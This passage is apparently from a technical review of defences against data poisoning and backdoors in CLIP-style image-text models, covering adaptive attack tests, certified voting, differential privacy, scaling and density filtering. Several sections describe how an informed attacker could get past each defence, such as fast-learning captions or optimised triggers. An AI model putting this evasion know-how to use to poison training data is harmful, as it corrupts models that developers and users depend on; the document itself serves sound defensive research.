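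One of Yang and colleagues' strong-attack tests of SafeCLIP used several triggers at once. It combined a patch, WaNet and Blended on COCO, and every attack failed. In one version the three triggers shared a total poison rate of 0.05%, or about 13 pairs each. Yang and colleagues say that WaNet and Blended need 0.15% to poison CLIP, so these attacks might have failed without any defence. Huang and colleagues used a higher poison rate and far more data, and found that about 30% of such attacks got past SafeCLIP.

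*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* describes the best-designed of these tests. The attacker can see all the data and knows the model's structure, but can't control the training. Over 100 steps, the attacker adjusts the trigger to lower the transport cost between each poisoned image and its false caption, the quantity OTCCLIP uses to choose captions. The attack had a 0% success rate on both COCO and Visual Genome.

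It is still unclear how much this proves. The paper doesn't report how well the optimised trigger works on an undefended model, and an ordinary patch succeeded only 6.9% of the time on Visual Genome. It also doesn't report whether the optimisation made OTCCLIP retrieve the attacker's captions more often, as intended. A trigger optimised for one set of encoders may also have little effect on encoders that start from random values. If so, the attack failed because its trigger was optimised for the wrong encoders, and a better attack might succeed.

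Ishmam and Thomas tested Semantic Shield with published triggers and ordinary false captions. An adaptive test could start with captions written to mislead the language model that lists the expected features.

### What would a convincing adaptive test need?

Researchers studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model, faced this problem earlier. Many defences that looked strong failed once other researchers designed attacks specifically for them. It therefore became normal to assume that the attacker knows the defence in full, and to count a failed attack as evidence that the defence works only if the attack was a serious attempt.

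A serious attempt to break these defences starts with the quantity each one bases its decision on. For SafeCLIP that is a pair's similarity after the warm-up, for RoCLIP the caption that an image retrieves, and for Semantic Shield the match between image patches and expected features. The attacker should optimise against encoders trained with the same defence, since under the threat models, the attacker knows the algorithm and its settings. Training one such encoder pair on CC3M would take somewhat more than 100 GPU hours, which a research group can manage.

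Besides the final success rate, the experiment should report whether the attack works on an undefended model with the same augmentation, and whether it changes the defence's decisions, for instance by getting more poisoned pairs into the safe set. If the attack also fails on the undefended model, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works. If an "adaptive" attack does no better on the second check than an ordinary one, the researchers should improve the attack before they credit the defence. Huang and colleagues' adaptive test of their own filter has this problem, because the attack made the poisoned pairs slightly easier to detect.

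The test should also use more target photos. If 16 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 target photos on which the attacks all fail, preferably spread over several training runs. For RoCLIP, the test should also measure success after each pass, not only after a re-pairing.

It would help if someone other than the defence's developers designed the attack. Developers have little reason to spend months trying to break their own method, and all five of their tests above take up only a few paragraphs.

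### Which premise would an informed attacker target?

SafeCLIP assumes that poisoned images and captions don't match, so the obvious target for an attacker who knows the defence is the way it measures mismatch. A poisoned pair can enter the safe set without looking like a good match, as long as it ranks above enough clean pairs. This gets easier as the safe set grows. By the last pass on a million pairs, a poisoned pair only needs to rank above about the worst 40%. Stopping the growth earlier would keep the threshold higher, but the model would learn from fewer captions.

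Using true captions removes the mismatch between image and caption, but this works only for backdoors. Targeted poisoning got through most often in the independent tests, even though it still needs the mismatch and so should be easier to stop. One reason may be that it needs so few pairs. Even a very good sorting step will miss some, and Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with three.

An attacker who knows RoCLIP may not need to hide anything. Each re-pairing pass weakens the false link, but the attack can still work if the link recovers in the ordinary passes in between. RoCLIP relies on the premise that poisoning takes repeated, uninterrupted training. The *ToxicTextCLIP* results suggest that this premise is already weak, because captions that only taught the link faster got past RoCLIP most of the time. OTCCLIP has better matching but the same gap, since it re-pairs images only in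 every second pass. An attack designed for fast learning, rather than for fooling the matching, would test OTCCLIP harder than the one in its paper.

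## Can a limit on the influence of poisoned pairs be guaranteed?

Each result so far concerns a particular attack, so a better attack could overturn it. A guarantee would cover every attack up to a certain size, so that no set of k added pairs could change the model's prediction for a given image. RoCLIP, SafeCLIP, Semantic Shield and OTCCLIP do not provide such a guarantee.

Two other approaches limit the influence of added pairs. One trains many separate models and combines their predictions by vote, and the other adds noise during training. Neither depends on judging whether a caption fits its image, so their limits also hold when the captions are true, the triggers are optimised or the attacker knows the defence. Both greatly reduce accuracy.

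### Separate models that vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the voting method for image classifiers. It has three steps.

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one part of the dataset. It uses only the example itself, so adding or removing other examples never moves it.
2. The training program trains one model on each part. It fixes the order of the examples and the random seed, so the same part always produces the same model.
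3. Every model votes on the class of a test image, and the class with the most votes wins.

The same method would work for CLIP if each model classified the image zero-shot and voted for the result.

An added pair reaches only one model. At worst, that model moves its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction withstands

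$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added pairs, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. This number is the image's certificate. If 400 models vote for "cat" and 320 for "dog", the margin is 80 and the prediction withstands at least 39 added pairs. To withstand the 35 pairs per photo that *ToxicTextCLIP* used, the margin must be above 70.

The certificate is still valid if the dataset is already poisoned, because removing a pair counts as one change, just as adding one does. If the dataset contains 35 poisoned pairs and an image's certificate is at least 35, the models would have made the same prediction without the poison. Swapping the picture in an existing pair counts as two changes, because it removes one pair and adds another.

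Certificates also cover backdoors, since the developer can compute one for an image that carries a trigger. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this assumes the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

### Why voting costs so much accuracy

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, and Levine and Feizi's results show how much this matters for different tasks. The last column gives the number of added or removed images the method withstands while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

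| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | none |

A model can learn a good deal about handwritten digits from fifty images, but not about photographs. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into more parts even made the certificates smaller, because the weaker models disagreed more, which shrank the margins.

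CLIP would need far more data per model. To withstand 35 poisoned pairs, a developer needs to split the data into at least 71 parts, and with exactly 71, every model must give the same answer. With 1,001 parts, a margin of about 7% of the votes is enough, but 3 million pairs would leave about 3,000 for each model. Ordinary CLIP reached 9.6% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with a million pairs, so models trained on 3,000 would probably do little better than chance.

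A larger dataset doesn't help if the attacker's share of it stays the same. At a poison rate of $r$, a dataset of $N$ pairs contains $rN$ poisoned ones, so the method needs more than $2rN$ parts. Each part then has fewer than $1/(2r)$ pairs, however large the dataset is. This limit is 5,000 pairs at a poison rate of 0.01%, and 1,000 at the 0.05% in SafeCLIP's main tests.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on a larger scale, on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model was 52.53% accurate. Accuracy fell to 35.92% with three parts, which can withstand at most one change, and to 18.29% with 16 parts, which can withstand at most eight. Computing time was a smaller problem. The 16 models were narrower than the single model and took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with its 5.3 hours, but they took almost six times as long to classify the test images.

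Voting also limits how developers can use the result. Many want to feed CLIP's vectors into another system, but the certificate applies only to the class that wins the vote.

### Later versions of the method

Several later methods get larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several overlapping training sets. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues calculate how many false labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming the worst case, in which one poisoned example can change a model's vote. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble that split the data into 10 parts then withstood up to 26.5% more false labels than one that used 1,000 parts did under the old assumption. But their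 exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks and covers only attackers who change labels.

Guarantees against false labels alone are much easier to obtain, because every model can learn from all the images and only the labels need to be divided among the models. Levine and Feizi's method for this case withstood 392 false labels on CIFAR-10 with 89.02% accuracy. Applying it to CLIP, with captions treated as labels, would leave the model open to the image-only attacks described earlier, because attackers can choose the images too and training would use all of them.

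Voting works better when the models share a good starting point. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned copies of a language model to choose software tools, each on one of 500 parts containing 100 examples. The median certificate was 249 changes, almost the maximum possible. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data and assumes that nobody poisoned the pretraining data. If a CLIP developer did the same, the guarantee would not cover the pretraining data, which these attacks target.

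Certificates describe the worst case, so voting may protect better in practice than they guarantee. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker let an attacker manipulate 10% of the data used to train language models on human preferences. Splitting the data into 20 parts and voting reduced the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.73%, although 20 parts can guarantee protection against only about ten changes.

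### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a way to train on sensitive records without revealing whether any one record was in the data. It does so by limiting how much one record can affect the result, so it also limits what a poisoned record can do. Formally, suppose two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ by one pair, and $M$ is a training procedure that involves randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $O$ of possible trained models,

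$$\Pr[M(D')\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D)\in O]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter limit, and $\delta$ is a small allowance, often about one divided by the number of training examples.

For poisoning, $O$ can be the set of models that classify a certain cat photo as a plane. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) derives a bound for several changed records by changing them one at a time and applying the limit at each step. With $k$ added pairs, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that $\delta$ is then multiplied by $(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$.

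At ε = 0.1, 35 poisoned pairs can multiply a probability by up to $e^{3.5}$, or about 33. If clean training had a 0.1% chance of producing the error, the attacker could raise it to at most about 3.3%, which is useful protection. If the chance was already 3%, the bound rises to about 100% and rules out nothing. At ε = 1, seven pairs make the bound useless even if the chance started at 0.1%.

The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that is longer than a fixed length C. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. A badly fitting pair therefore can't influence the update much more than other pairs can, and the noise hides most of the influence it still has.

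This doesn't work directly with the contrastive loss, because each caption is also a wrong answer for every other image in the batch, so adding one pair can change all the gradients. In *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain that in a batch of B pairs, the sum can change by up to (2B + 1)C instead of C. For their batches of about 8,192 pairs, the noise would have to be about 16,000 times as large.

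DP-GCL divides each batch into random groups of about 16 pairs, compares images and captions only within a group, and limits the size of each group's gradient to C. Each pair affects only one group's gradient, so changing a pair can change the sum of the gradients by at most 2C. The drawback is that each image has only about 15 wrong captions to learn from instead of thousands.

### What private training has achieved

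In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoided the contrastive loss by training a model to write each image's caption, so that every pair has a separate loss. The model first learned basic visual features from artificial textures, then trained on up to 233 million pairs from the web. The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet. The linear probes used ten labelled images per class.

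| Training pairs | ε | One added pair can multiply a probability by | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 233 million | no privacy | no limit | 25.2% | 57.9% |
| 233 million | 8 | 2,981 | 7.8% | 31.8% |
| 233 million | 2 | 7.4 | 3.2% | 23.9% |
| 233 million | 1 | 2.7 | 1.1% | 19.9% |
| 23 million | 8 | 2,981 | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| 2.3 million | 8 | 2,981 | 0.1% | 8.1% |

With 2.3 million pairs, about the size of the datasets in most poisoning experiments, zero-shot accuracy was no better than chance. Yet ε = 8 guarantees almost no protection against even one poisoned pair. The strictest setting, ε = 1, is still ten times the 0.1 in the calculation above, and the model lost nearly all of its zero-shot accuracy there. The image encoder was less affected, as a linear probe trained on all of ImageNet's labels reached 63.4% at ε = 8, compared with 77.5% without differential privacy.

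Private fine-tuning of an existing CLIP model looks much better. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI*, reached 94.74% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, against 95.07% without privacy. But the model scored 88.31% before this fine-tuning, so most of its ability came from pretraining, which the guarantee doesn't cover. DP-GCL's image-caption tests also started from a trained CLIP model. At ε = 1, the right description was among the top ten results for 55.8% of pedestrian photos, up from 15.5%.

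Differential privacy may protect better in practice than its bound guarantees, as *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports, but the evidence is mixed. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier work in which DP-SGD gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks but did poorly against backdoors. A developer who relies on such results has an empirical defence rather than a guarantee, and it needs the same adaptive tests as other empirical defences.

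### The conflict with learning rare facts

Part of this drawback is unavoidable. If no set of 35 pairs can change a prediction, then 35 true pairs can't change it either. Suppose a dataset contains 35 correctly captioned photos of a rare bird, and without them the voting models would label the bird a sparrow by a margin of 100 votes. The true captions can affect at most 35 models, so the prediction remains "sparrow". The certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a certified prediction can still be wrong.

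*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a general form of this limit. If even the best learning method needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. The paper proves this for several simplified tasks, including one in which each input's label is unrelated to the others, so a model can only memorise. If a fact appears in one pair in 100,000, a model needs about 100,000 pairs to come across it. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, the limit would then be about 30 poisoned pairs, the same as the number of true pairs containing the fact.

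The conjecture is less discouraging for common subjects, since a model can learn what a cat looks like from relatively few pairs. It also suggests that the voting method could be improved by using models that learn more from less data. Wang and colleagues doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy by changing only the augmentation.

Rare examples matter because web data has many subjects that each appear only a few times. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model may have to memorise such examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested this on ImageNet by estimating how much training on each example raises the chance that the model predicts its label. For about 32% of the examples, the increase was at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these examples lowered test accuracy by about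 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

The strongly memorised examples were a mixture of unusual pictures and mislabelled ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, describes the two as statistically indistinguishable during training. A defence that filters pairs only by how rare or hard to learn they are will therefore discard both.

Average accuracy can hide this harm. The difference between 3.4 and 2.6 points is small, but the loss may fall mostly on a few subjects. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that removing a rare group sharply lowers accuracy on the test examples that depend on it and leaves the rest unaffected. The damage may also spread to unseen combinations of rare features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows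 in a simplified linear model that memorising rare features separately can help a model handle such combinations.

The accuracy figures for RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP are averages over whole benchmarks, so such a loss would barely change them. These defences could avoid part of the conflict, because they use a pair's content as well as its rarity. A correct caption for a rare bird still matches the picture, although the encoders may not detect the match early in training.

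A direct test would be to add 35 true pairs about a subject that appears nowhere else in the data and 35 false pairs about a common one. If the defended model learned the true pairs but not the false ones, the defence would be responding to false captions and not just rare ones.

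## Would the protection carry over to full-scale pretraining?

The published tests of RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP used at most 3 million image-caption pairs, while developers now train on billions. The ideas behind these defences might still work at that scale, but the schedules and settings would have to change, and nobody seems to have tested a version with those changes.

### How far apart are the two scales?

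SafeCLIP's largest experiment trained a ResNet-50 on 3 million pairs for 48 passes, so the model processed 144 million examples in its main training. Most other experiments were smaller, and the smallest used the 80,000 pairs in COCO.

Several recent models show current practice. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of image-text models from Google DeepMind. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tuned CLIP's training on a fixed dataset before scaling it up. *TIPSv2* (2026) covers a smaller run on heavily filtered data, and *Clipstral* (2026) covers an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The number of passes below is the number of examples processed divided by the number of image-text pairs.

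| Training run | Pairs | Examples processed | Passes, roughly | Batch size | Image-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCLIP's largest test | 3 million | 144 million | 48 | 512 | InfoNCE |
| TIPSv2 | 116 million | 770 million | 7 | 8,192 | Contrastive, plus image-only losses |
| Perception Encoder, tuning runs | 2.3 billion | 24 billion | 10 | 64,000 | InfoNCE |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion images, 12 billion captions | 40 billion | 3 to 4 | 32,000 | Sigmoid, plus captioning |
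| Clipstral | 7.6 billion | 55 billion | 7 | 150,000 | InfoNCE |

*MobileCLIP2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's original CLIP processed 13 billion examples, or about 32 passes over its 400 million pairs. The newer runs use far more data and repeat each pair much less.

### Schedules built for many passes

SafeCLIP makes six passes over the data before its main training starts, which is more than SigLIP 2 makes in its whole training run. If the safe set started at 18% of the data, as it did on CC3M, and grew at the published rate, it would reach only about 25% after seven passes, and the model would never learn from three quarters of the captions.

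The warm-up should probably be measured in examples rather than passes, though. SafeCLIP's five single-modality passes on CC3M covered 15 million examples, and 0.2% of Clipstral's data would supply as many. A developer could warm the model up on a small random sample and then score pairs that it had never trained on. The model would then have little chance to learn the poison before the developer sorted the pairs. A large model might need a longer warm-up, but the dataset is big enough for one.

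The small safe set might not matter much either, since 18% of 7.6 billion pairs is still about 1.4 billion. If the developer kept Clipstral's budget of 55 billion examples, the model would train on each safe pair about 41 times instead of 7. OpenAI made 32 passes over its data, which suggests that this much repetition is workable, but the model would also train about 41 times on any poisoned pair that got into the safe set.

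Some developers already start with images alone. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained a Meta model to fill in missing parts of pictures, which can't teach it a false caption. But before the image-caption stage, they also trained it to predict hashtags from social media posts, and whoever writes a post chooses its hashtags. A defence that began at the image-caption stage could therefore start with an encoder that was already poisoned.

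In a run of three or four passes over the data, RoCLIP's standard schedule would re-pair images only once, in the third pass. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, backdoors in captions worked more than 40% of the time after two to three passes on CC3M. Re-pairing every third batch instead of every third pass would avoid this delay, once the encoders were good enough to find sensible captions.

Fewer passes also make the attacker's work slightly harder. The three poisoned pairs in Carlini and Terzis's experiment were seen a total of 90 times over 30 passes. With seven passes, an attacker would need about 13 pairs for the same exposure. Some ways of preparing data reduce that number. Mishra and colleagues repeat pairs about rare subjects more often, and they split captions into sentences and pair each sentence with the image, so one poisoned post could appear several times in each pass.

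Augmentation provided much of the protection in RoCLIP's ablation, and large training runs differ in how much of it they use. Bolya and colleagues use heavy random cropping, brightness changes and flips because these improve accuracy. *Clipstral* describes milder crops that keep between 50% and 100% of the image's area. If all sizes in that range are equally likely, a crop completely removes RoCLIP's corner trigger only about half the time, compared with 94% for the stronger crop considered earlier. When Tschannen and colleagues add image-only losses late in training, they compute the image-text losses on the original image, because augmentation can harm the match between image and text. Using RoCLIP or SafeCLIP in such a run would mean dropping that precaution or losing part of the protection.

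### A caption pool for billions of pairs

RoCLIP's pool holds 2% of the dataset, which for Clipstral's data would be 152 million captions. The caption vectors would take about 300 gigabytes, and each batch would need 23 trillion comparisons, compared with about 10 million in RoCLIP's main experiment. Replacing the whole pool would take about 1,000 batches instead of 39, so many of its vectors would come from an older version of the model.

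The pool probably doesn't need to grow with the dataset, because the chance of finding a caption about cats depends on how common such captions are, not on the total number of pairs. Rare subjects are the exception. A subject that appears in one caption in 10 million still has 760 pairs in Clipstral's data, enough to learn from, but a pool of a million captions has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

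A small pool causes a different problem with large batches. If RoCLIP matches each of 32,768 images to one of 20,000 captions, more than 12,000 images must share a caption with another image. Its loss treats the captions retrieved for other images as wrong answers, so a shared caption would count as both right and wrong for the same image. The developer could leave such duplicates out of the loss. A batch this large could also serve as its own pool, since the ordinary loss already compares every image in the batch with every caption in it.

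### Does the sigmoid loss change anything?

InfoNCE makes the captions in a batch compete for each image. The SigLIP models instead treat every combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question. In the form given in *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), an image and its own caption, with similarity $s_+$, contribute

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(a s_+ + b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

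where $a$ and $b$ are numbers that the model learns. Every other combination contributes $-\log\sigma(-(as+b))$, so training pushes it apart. If $q=\sigma(as_+ + b)$ is the probability the model gives to the image and its caption belonging together, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_+} = -a\,(1-q)$$

The pull under the sigmoid loss has the same form as InfoNCE's, (1 − p)/τ. A poisoned pair with a probability of 0.01 again gets about ten times the pull of a clean pair with a probability of 0.9, so the sigmoid loss offers no protection by itself.

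Poisoned pairs might do slightly less damage to what the model already knows under the sigmoid loss than under InfoNCE. When a cat photo has a plane caption, InfoNCE pushes the photo unusually hard away from genuine cat captions. With the sigmoid loss, that push depends only on the photo and the cat caption, so it is no stronger than for a correctly captioned cat photo. I expect the benefit to be small, since the sigmoid loss still pulls the photo towards the false caption.

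Re-pairing and withholding should both work with the sigmoid loss, because they only change which image-caption combinations count as matches. But in SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues also train a decoder to write each image's caption, and they give its loss the same weight as the sigmoid loss. A defence that changed only the sigmoid loss would still let the false caption affect the image encoder through the decoder. SafeCLIP could withhold both losses, but RoCLIP would have to store the text of the captions in its pool as well as their vectors.

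*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends the same loss from images to video and sound, but there seem to be no tests of these defences on either.

### What happens as models and datasets grow?

Most of the defence experiments used a ResNet-50, but nearly all current image encoders are vision transformers. Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP once on a small transformer, ViT-B/32, with 0.05% of the data poisoned. Targeted poisoning and a patch backdoor both had a 0% success rate. The paper gives no success rate for an undefended transformer, so the attacks may have been weaker on ViT-B/32 than on a ResNet-50 even without the defence.

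Model size is a bigger unknown. Carlini and Terzis's evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor only covers models with up to about 30 million parameters, whereas Clipstral's image encoder has 409 million and Meta's largest models have about 2 billion.

The only direct evidence on dataset size comes from SafeCLIP's first sorting of CC3M and two smaller subsets of it. The last column gives a range because, as mentioned earlier, the denominator is unclear.

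| Pairs | Safe set, share of data | Pairs in the safe set | Share of poisoned pairs that got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.25% | 6,250 | 0.2–3.5% |
| 1 million | 11.38% | 114,000 | 0.09–0.75% |
| 3 million | 17.79% | 534,000 | 0.2–1.2% |

The safe set's growing share is encouraging because the model can use more of the captions from the start, but the growth may reflect longer training rather than more data. If the warm-up was five passes each time, the model trained on about 30 times as many examples with the largest subset as with the smallest. The sorting also put a larger share of the poison in the safe set at 3 million pairs than at 1 million. Clipstral's dataset is about 2,500 times larger than the largest subset, which is too big a jump to extrapolate from three points.

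### Do attackers need a fixed share or a fixed number?

If an attack needs to poison a fixed share of the data, a larger dataset protects the model because the attacker has to plant more pairs. At a share of 0.01%, that would mean 760,000 pairs in Clipstral's data. But if the attack needs only a fixed number of pairs, a few hundred may be enough for a dataset of any size.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, regardless of the size of the training set, comes from language models. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more data. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

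Poison can also harm language models in ways that depend on its share of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how mixing in gibberish or text in the wrong language affects performance on clean text. This is general damage rather than a specific error chosen by an attacker. The effect of a given poison rate changed with model size and over the course of training.

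No comparable study of CLIP seems to exist. The closest is Carlini and Terzis's experiment with a fixed 300 poisoned pairs, in which adding clean data did not weaken the pairs' effect. They used batches of 1,024 throughout, which could matter a great deal because the loss averages over the batch. In a batch of 150,000, each poisoned pair has about 150 times less weight in a training step. In a dataset large enough for full-scale pretraining, nearly all 300 pairs would fall in different batches, so their combined weight in a single step would rarely offset this. A higher learning rate might offset some of it. The number of poisoned pairs an attack needs could therefore rise at full scale, even if it stays constant when only the dataset grows.

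In the one large CLIP experiment, Carlini and colleagues attacked LAION-400M by swapping 1,000 pictures, and the attack worked more often than not. This suggests that the number of poisoned images an attack needs doesn't rise very far as the dataset grows.

If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned pairs, whatever the size of the dataset, it would be easier to carry out at full scale, but SafeCLIP might also sort the data more easily. An attacker who planted 1,000 pairs in Clipstral's data would poison only 0.000013% of it, far below the 0.05% in SafeCLIP's tests. So few pairs would hardly reinforce one another during a short warm-up. If between 0.09% and 1.2% of them got through the sorting, as happened with the two larger subsets, about 1 to 12 would reach the safe set. That might be too few to do harm, although the model would train on them repeatedly.

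Researchers could test much of this without a full-scale run by planting the same few hundred poisoned pairs in datasets of 3, 30 and 100 million pairs, with and without a defence, and varying the batch size separately. Carlini and Terzis needed about 600 GPU-hours to train a small model on 450 million examples, so seven passes over 100 million pairs would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours.

### Running costs

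RoCLIP added little training time at the scale of its own tests. In a run on 100,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues measured 506.0 seconds without the defence and 538.7 with it, an increase of about 6%. Training with augmentation alone took 537.0 seconds, so the caption pool added less than two seconds. At full scale, the time added by the pool would depend on its size, as the comparison counts above show.

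SafeCLIP's increase of about 30% in training time assumes 32 main passes over which to spread the warm-up. For $n$ main passes, the increase as a fraction of ordinary training time is

$$\frac{6.35}{n} + 0.1$$

The increase is about 100% with 7 passes and about 170% with 4. Clipstral's image-text stage took about 75,000 GPU-hours, so the published schedule would add roughly another 75,000. Cutting the five single-modality passes to one would reduce the increase to about 44%, and in the earlier experiment one pass still kept 99% of the poison out of the safe set. Warming up on a small sample could reduce the increase to about 15%, most of it from re-scoring the pairs.

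OTCCLIP would need the most computation. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* acknowledges that the Sinkhorn iterations could limit its use on large datasets. SigLIP 2 divides an image into 256 patches and a caption into up to 64 pieces. With SigLIP 2's batch size and OTCCLIP's pool of 10,000 captions, one re-pairing step would require solving about 330 million transport problems and computing 5 trillion patch-to-word similarities, which the algorithm then rescales 100 times. Using whole-image vectors to shortlist ten captions per image would cut the number of transport problems a thousandfold, but a good caption could miss the shortlist, which would bring back some of the weakness that OTCCLIP's finer matching is meant to fix.

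### Has any developer adopted these defences?

There seems to be no public report of a developer using RoCLIP, SafeCLIP, Semantic Shield or OTCCLIP in a large training run. The published image-text recipes for SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and Clipstral include no step meant to stop poisoning, though developers may keep security measures private. None of the four methods has been tested on more than 3 million pairs, so developers have little reason to risk an expensive run on one.

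Mishra and colleagues come closest, with two measures against accidental noise. They discard pairs that an existing CLIP-style model scores as a poor match, and they add label smoothing to the contrastive loss, which lowers the target probability for an image's own caption to slightly below 1. Together, these measures raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 71.7% to 72.8%. Label smoothing changes the training objective, but it would do little against poison. With a target of 0.9, the pull on a pair with probability p becomes roughly (0.9 − p)/τ. This removes all the pull from a clean pair that has reached 0.9, but only about 10% from a poisoned pair at 0.01.

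## How does this compare with filtering the data first or repairing the model afterwards?

A developer can also filter the data or repair the model without changing the training method. Filtering removes suspicious pairs before training, much as Mishra and colleagues discard badly matched pairs to reduce noise. Repair means training a finished model further on clean data until the backdoor stops working. The best filters and repairs have stopped more backdoors than RoCLIP or SafeCLIP with less loss of accuracy, but most of them need an already trained model or clean data that the developer has to trust.

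### Finding the poison by letting a model learn it

SafeCLIP tries to sort the pairs before the model has learned the poison. Huang and colleagues instead train an ordinary CLIP model on the untrusted data, use its vectors to find the poisoned pairs, then discard the model and train a new one on the remaining pairs.

Their method, local-density detection, exploits a side effect of the attack. Once the model has learned a trigger, it places the triggered images in a region of their own, far from other images. To score an image, the program draws a random batch of 2,048 pairs and finds the 16 vectors nearest to the image. At a poison rate of 0.01%, such a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image's neighbours are nearly all clean and distant. The simplest version of the score is

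$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ vectors nearest to image $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from a vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. An ordinary image scores about 1. If an image's 16th neighbour is twice as far away as its neighbours' own 16th neighbours, it scores 2. The version used for filtering, DAO, also adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

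The score doesn't depend on whether the image matches its caption, so the method can work even when poisoned images have true captions. With a ResNet-50, poisoned pairs outranked clean ones at least 97% of the time in all ten attacks. These included the backdoor with true captions, where SafeCLIP's sorting did no better than chance. With a vision transformer, the figure for that backdoor fell to 71%. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 even if the final model has a different architecture.

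They removed the highest-scoring 10% of the pairs and retrained from scratch. The table compares the remaining attack success with the RoCLIP and SafeCLIP results from the same experiments. The last column shows the results when they also added a single-modality loss during retraining.

| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Density filtering | Density filtering and single-modality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
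| Patch, true captions | 0% | 19.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Photo filter | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Blended | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Three triggers, several classes | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The combination kept every attack's success rate at or below 0.3%, and its zero-shot accuracy of 17.4–17.9% was slightly higher than the undefended model's. This is the best result in any independent test of RoCLIP or SafeCLIP, though the targeted figure is again based on one photo. Filtering alone lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, partly because some of the discarded pairs were useless, such as those with placeholder pictures for deleted photos.

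The method should weaken when poisoned images are common enough to be one another's neighbours. At a poison rate of 1%, a batch contains about 20 of them, more than the 16 neighbours used to compute the score. Huang and colleagues report that detection still works at 10%, presumably with different settings. A more certain drawback is that the method roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Scoring CC3M takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, but that excludes the first training run.

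### CASCADE

Other filters avoid the extra training run by starting with a public model. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such filter, CASCADE, which works in three steps.

1. A pretrained CLIP model encodes the image, and part of a captioning model turns the result into a text vector that describes the picture.
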